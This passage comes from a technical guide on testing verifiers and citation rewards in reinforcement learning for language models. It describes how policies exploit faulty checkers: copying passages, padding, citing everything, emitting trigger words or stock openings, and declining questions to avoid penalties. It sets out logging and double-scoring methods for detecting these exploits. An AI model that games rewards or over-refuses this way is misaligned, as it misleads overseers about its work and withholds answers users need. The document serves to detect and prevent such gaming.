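| Copied passages | **2.50** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Trivial sentences | 2.17 | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Irrelevant sources | 1.50 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Broken tag | 0 | **0.8** | 0.8 |

The first row of bad answers gets 1.50 only if the existence check accepts an empty list. The last two columns apply only if the parser can read the answer despite the missing tag.

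The copied answer scores higher than the honest answer under all three rewards. Per-claim F1 also scores three other bad answers above the honest one, though this is reasonable for the answer with the broken tag, because its citations are better. The gated reward scores that broken-tag answer below one with irrelevant sources. The share of supported sentences ignores citation markers, so answers that differ only in their markers tie, and a policy has no reason to cite anything.

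The result also depends on how good the honest answer is. If it cited only [1] and [2], its gated reward would be 2.0, and both the trivial answer and the one that cites everything would score higher. A designer should therefore include several honest answers of the quality that the untrained policy produces. A refusal is also worth adding, because a checker may give it a full support score.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) automated this kind of test for programs that check mathematics answers, tool calls and code. Ray generated wrong answers of known types and ran each through a deliberately faulty checker and a stricter one. The faulty mathematics checker looked for the right number anywhere in the response and accepted 83% of the wrong answers.

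Ray then added fixes one at a time. In a set of 120 wrong answers, requiring a marked final answer cut the number accepted from 100 to 28. A check for contradictory answers caught none of the remaining 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance caught them all. Adding fixes one at a time shows where the errors come from, although the number of errors attributed to each fix depends on the order.

The test set should also include correct answers, and the program should count parsing failures separately. One existing validator rejected all 80 of Ray's faulty tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them. It would have rejected correct calls in the same format too.

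### Measuring the checker's errors

The next step needs citations that people have labelled as good or bad. A false acceptance is a bad citation that the checker passes, and a false rejection is a good one that it fails. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) provides a public set of 1,444 citations from information science articles, labelled by three experts. Labels from the designer's own field are better. The sample must be fairly large, because a checker that rejects all 100 bad citations in a sample could still have a false-acceptance rate of about 3%.

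A checker can reject supported claims or accept unsupported ones. In *AtomCite* (2026), which tests citations to pages of scanned documents, a checker that read only the extracted text caught more than 99% of the errors but rejected nearly half of the supported claims. In one test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of LLM judges with reference texts accepted all 300 correct claims but also 42 of 300 corrupted ones. The corruptions added statements that the references didn't mention, and the judges were checking whether claims were consistent with the references, not whether the references supported them. An earlier version of the paper reported no false acceptances because its analysis used the correct labels instead of the judges' verdicts.

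#### How each error changes what training reinforces

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect of random errors on GRPO when the reward is 0 or 1. On average, the advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by

J / σ, where J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

and σ is the standard deviation of the measured rewards. If J is positive, the policy learns in the right direction. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to prefer bad answers.

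The table applies this formula to two policies, one right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Training reinforces accepted answers and discourages rejected ones.

| Good answers | Checker's errors | Accepted answers that are bad | Rejected answers that are good | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0% | 0% | 2.50 |
| 20% | 20% false acceptances | 44% | 0% | 1.67 |
| 20% | 20% false rejections | 0% | 5% | 2.18 |
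| 80% | None | 0% | 0% | 2.50 |
| 80% | 20% false acceptances | 5% | 0% | 2.18 |
| 80% | 20% false rejections | 0% | 44% | 1.67 |

Although J is 0.8 in every row with errors, false acceptances do more harm when good answers are rare, as they often are early in training. False rejections do more harm when good answers are common.

In experiments, false acceptances have usually done more harm than false rejections. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added random errors to the checker while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. Average accuracy over three seeds was 48.4% with no added errors, 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances.

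#### Errors that a policy can trigger

Both rates are averages, so they may not show which errors the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that this matters more than how often an error occurs. In one experiment they describe, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and training lowered accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

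Suppose such a trigger appears in 1% of wrong answers before training, and the checker makes no other errors. The checker's false-acceptance rate is then 1% and its J is 0.99, which is nearly perfect. But every answer with the trigger earns full reward, so GRPO makes the trigger more common and raises the false-acceptance rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also warns that neither J nor the overall error rate predicts how training will go when errors are systematic.

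A designer should read the bad citations that the checker accepted and look for something they share, such as a stock phrase or the same position in the answer. The next test set should include many more examples of any pattern found. If the checker is an LLM judge, the designer should also test it with empty answers, single punctuation marks and stock openings. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted them.

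The error rates need measuring again during training. In a study outside reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers that one checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger. Labelling a sample of the policy's latest answers would reveal such a change. Rescoring a fixed set of citations is instead meant to detect drift in the judge itself, as in Naboulsi's study.

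### What to log during training

Training logs alone aren't enough to show that a checker is accepting wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved this by comparing a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the policy changes in the same way and the logs have the same distribution. Any alarm based only on the logs would therefore go off equally often in both.

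Logs are still useful to a designer who knows what good answers look like. If copying rises sharply, for example, the designer has reason to read some of the answers. The table lists what to record at regular intervals, preferably on a fixed set of questions.

| Quantity | Pattern | Likely exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per claim | Rises, while the number of distinct sources stays the same | Repeating a safe citation |
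| Citations per claim | Rises along with the number of distinct sources, but support does not improve | Citing everything |
| Citations per claim | Falls towards zero | Avoiding penalties for bad citations |
| Copy share | Rises with the support score | Copying passages |
| Length | Falls as the support score rises | Dropping every claim that might fail |
| Length | Rises to the token limit | Padding |
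| Refusal rate | Rises on questions that the passages answer | Declining to avoid errors |
| Each reward part | The total rises, but the citation or answer score doesn't | Collecting the easy parts |
| Groups with no reward variance | Rises while the reward stays low | Settling on one safe template, or failing the same gate every time |

The share of groups with no reward variance is hard to interpret without the average reward. If each of eight rollouts independently has a 95% chance of passing an all-or-nothing check, all eight pass in 66% of groups, and the policy has almost mastered the check. If the chance is 5%, all eight fail in 66% of groups, and the policy is learning very little.

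Pham and colleagues set numerical limits for such warnings. They flag a shortcut if the copy share, the share of vacuous sentences or the refusal rate rises more than 3 percentage points above the untrained model's, or if answers fall below 85% of their original length. These limits are a reasonable starting point, and all of them should be active at the same time because penalizing one shortcut can lead the policy to adopt another.

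The share of answers that the parser can read, which collapsed in *Better Call Reward*, also belongs in the log.

### Scoring the same output twice

Helff and colleagues detected exploitation by scoring each output on their train puzzles with both checkers. The weaker checker tests only the labels, while the stricter one renames the trains first. An output that passes the weaker check but fails the stricter one is a shortcut. The method needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning. Some shortcuts were well disguised, such as a GPT-5 output that looked like a general rule about cars but only listed individual cars by name.

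The training experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and ran for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. With the weaker checker as the reward, the training score and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. After that, the training score kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, a gap that the training reward alone would not have shown.

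The experiment covers one type of puzzle, and citations have no equally clean test. A designer can still compute a stricter score, leave it out of the reward, and track the gap between it and the reward. For example, the stricter score could be the per-claim F1 with no credit for copied or trivial sentences. In the table of hand-written answers, the copied answer would fall from 1.0 to 0 and the trivial one from 1.0 to 0.2, while the honest answer would stay at 0.6. The answer that cites everything would keep its 0.8, so detecting it would require another test, such as ALCE's citation precision.

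### Evaluating with other checkers and with people

A gain on the training checker may not appear in a different evaluation. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated five published methods for making models more accurate. They trained the same base model with each method and tested the results on a common benchmark. None of the trained models did substantially better than the base model.

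One of the five was FactGRPO, the reward for precision, detail and relevance that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed. The table shows the precision of long answers, which is the share of their claims that the evidence supports.

| Questions | Published | Reproduced | Share of published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 | 5% |
| General factual requests | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 | 14% |

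The reproduction recovered about a tenth of the published gain, and the number of supported claims per answer fell instead of rising. But it ran for only 400 steps, 11% of the original training, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a small gain for this reason. The result shows what a short run achieves and doesn't refute the original claim.

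#### Leaving out the relevance reward

Amatya and colleagues accidentally left the relevance part of the reward out of their first run, then trained again with the full reward. The two models received the same grade on about 80% of short questions, and their scores on long answers differed by less than two points. Even when only relevant claims counted, precision on biographies was 31.6% without the relevance reward and 30.1% with it.

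This seems to conflict with the original experiments, in which the relevance reward raised the win rate considerably, but the reproduction measured precision instead. Its 400 steps may also have been too few for the relevance reward to have an effect. That reward contributed only about 0.03 to the average reward, so it had little influence on training.

Amatya and colleagues also describe the model as exploiting the reward with filler, meaning true claims that don't address the question. The reward does rise with the number of filler claims. But filler appeared in 36% of the model's biographies, compared with a range of 36% to 46% across methods that produced long answers, so it was no more common with this reward than with the others. A designer who finds an exploit in a trained model should check how common it is without the suspect reward.

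#### Percentages that hide missing answers

KnowRL, another of the five methods, shows why an evaluation should report counts as well as percentages. On 500 short questions, training raised the published model's accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the original claim. But that accuracy excludes questions the model declined, and their share rose from 10% to 93%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

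Citation precision can mislead in the same way if the calculation leaves out answers with no citations. Reporting the number of supported claims per question alongside precision would reveal the problem.

#### How much to trust the evaluation

The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of training method. A true claim can fail a check because the evidence doesn't mention it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed.

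Two authors also labelled 300 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. On the claims where they agreed with each other, the checker was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Labelling only the accepted claims would have made this checker look almost perfect, so a designer should have people label both accepted and rejected claims.

People need to label a fairly large sample to confirm a realistic improvement. In the study by Pham and colleagues, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like that, a designer would need about 450 sentences from each model, assuming that errors in different sentences are independent. Sentences from the same answer often share errors, so the real number is higher. The annotators shouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

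### Testing a repair: the FORK reward

After changing a reward to block an exploit, the designer has to check that the change doesn't create another. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example, though not one involving citations. It started with a reward for the share of rubric items an answer covers. This is a form of recall, so it doesn't penalise extra text. Training with it made answers almost four times as long and much less precise.

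Their alternative, FORK, combines recall with a precision score:

1. An LLM splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. Each rubric item has one point of credit, which the program divides equally among the units that address it.
3. An LLM grader sets a threshold, and units with at least that much credit count as necessary.
4. The grader also judges whether each unit is factually correct.
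5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is the F-beta score of precision and recall.

If two sentences address the same item and no other, each gets 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, neither would count as necessary, although the reader needs one of them. The policy can raise its score by deleting one of the two, as it can with partly redundant citations under ALCE's precision rule.

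Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. GPT-5.4, which was not used in training, measured recall and precision and compared each model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage plus two general items, "necessary" and "correct" | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
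| F1, with the grader judging necessity directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The win rate rose from 3.1% with the original coverage reward to 68.0%. The abstract understates this improvement because it gives the starting figure as 10.6%, which is the win rate of another method that adds rubric items during training.

Adding two general rubric items barely helped, probably because they were only a small part of a long weighted list. Combining precision and recall with a simple average raised precision to 55.3 but lowered recall to 26.2, because a high score on one can offset a low score on the other.

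The evidence for a precision score is strong, but the evidence for FORK's credit system is weaker. With a different judge prompt, FORK had a win rate of 84.8%, and the simpler version, which judges necessity directly, had 84.6%. No human evaluators compared the answers, and the main experiments used one base model.

On the hand-written answers, this repair would block one exploit of a citation reward and miss two others. Suppose the rubric lists five facts, the honest answer covers four of them and the copied answer covers all five. With β = 1 and a threshold of 1, the honest answer scores 0.8. The trivial answer covers one fact in five sentences, so its precision and recall are both 0.2, and its score falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The copied answer still scores 1.0, and the answer that cites every source still scores the same as the honest one, because FORK's precision score checks neither copying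 nor citations.
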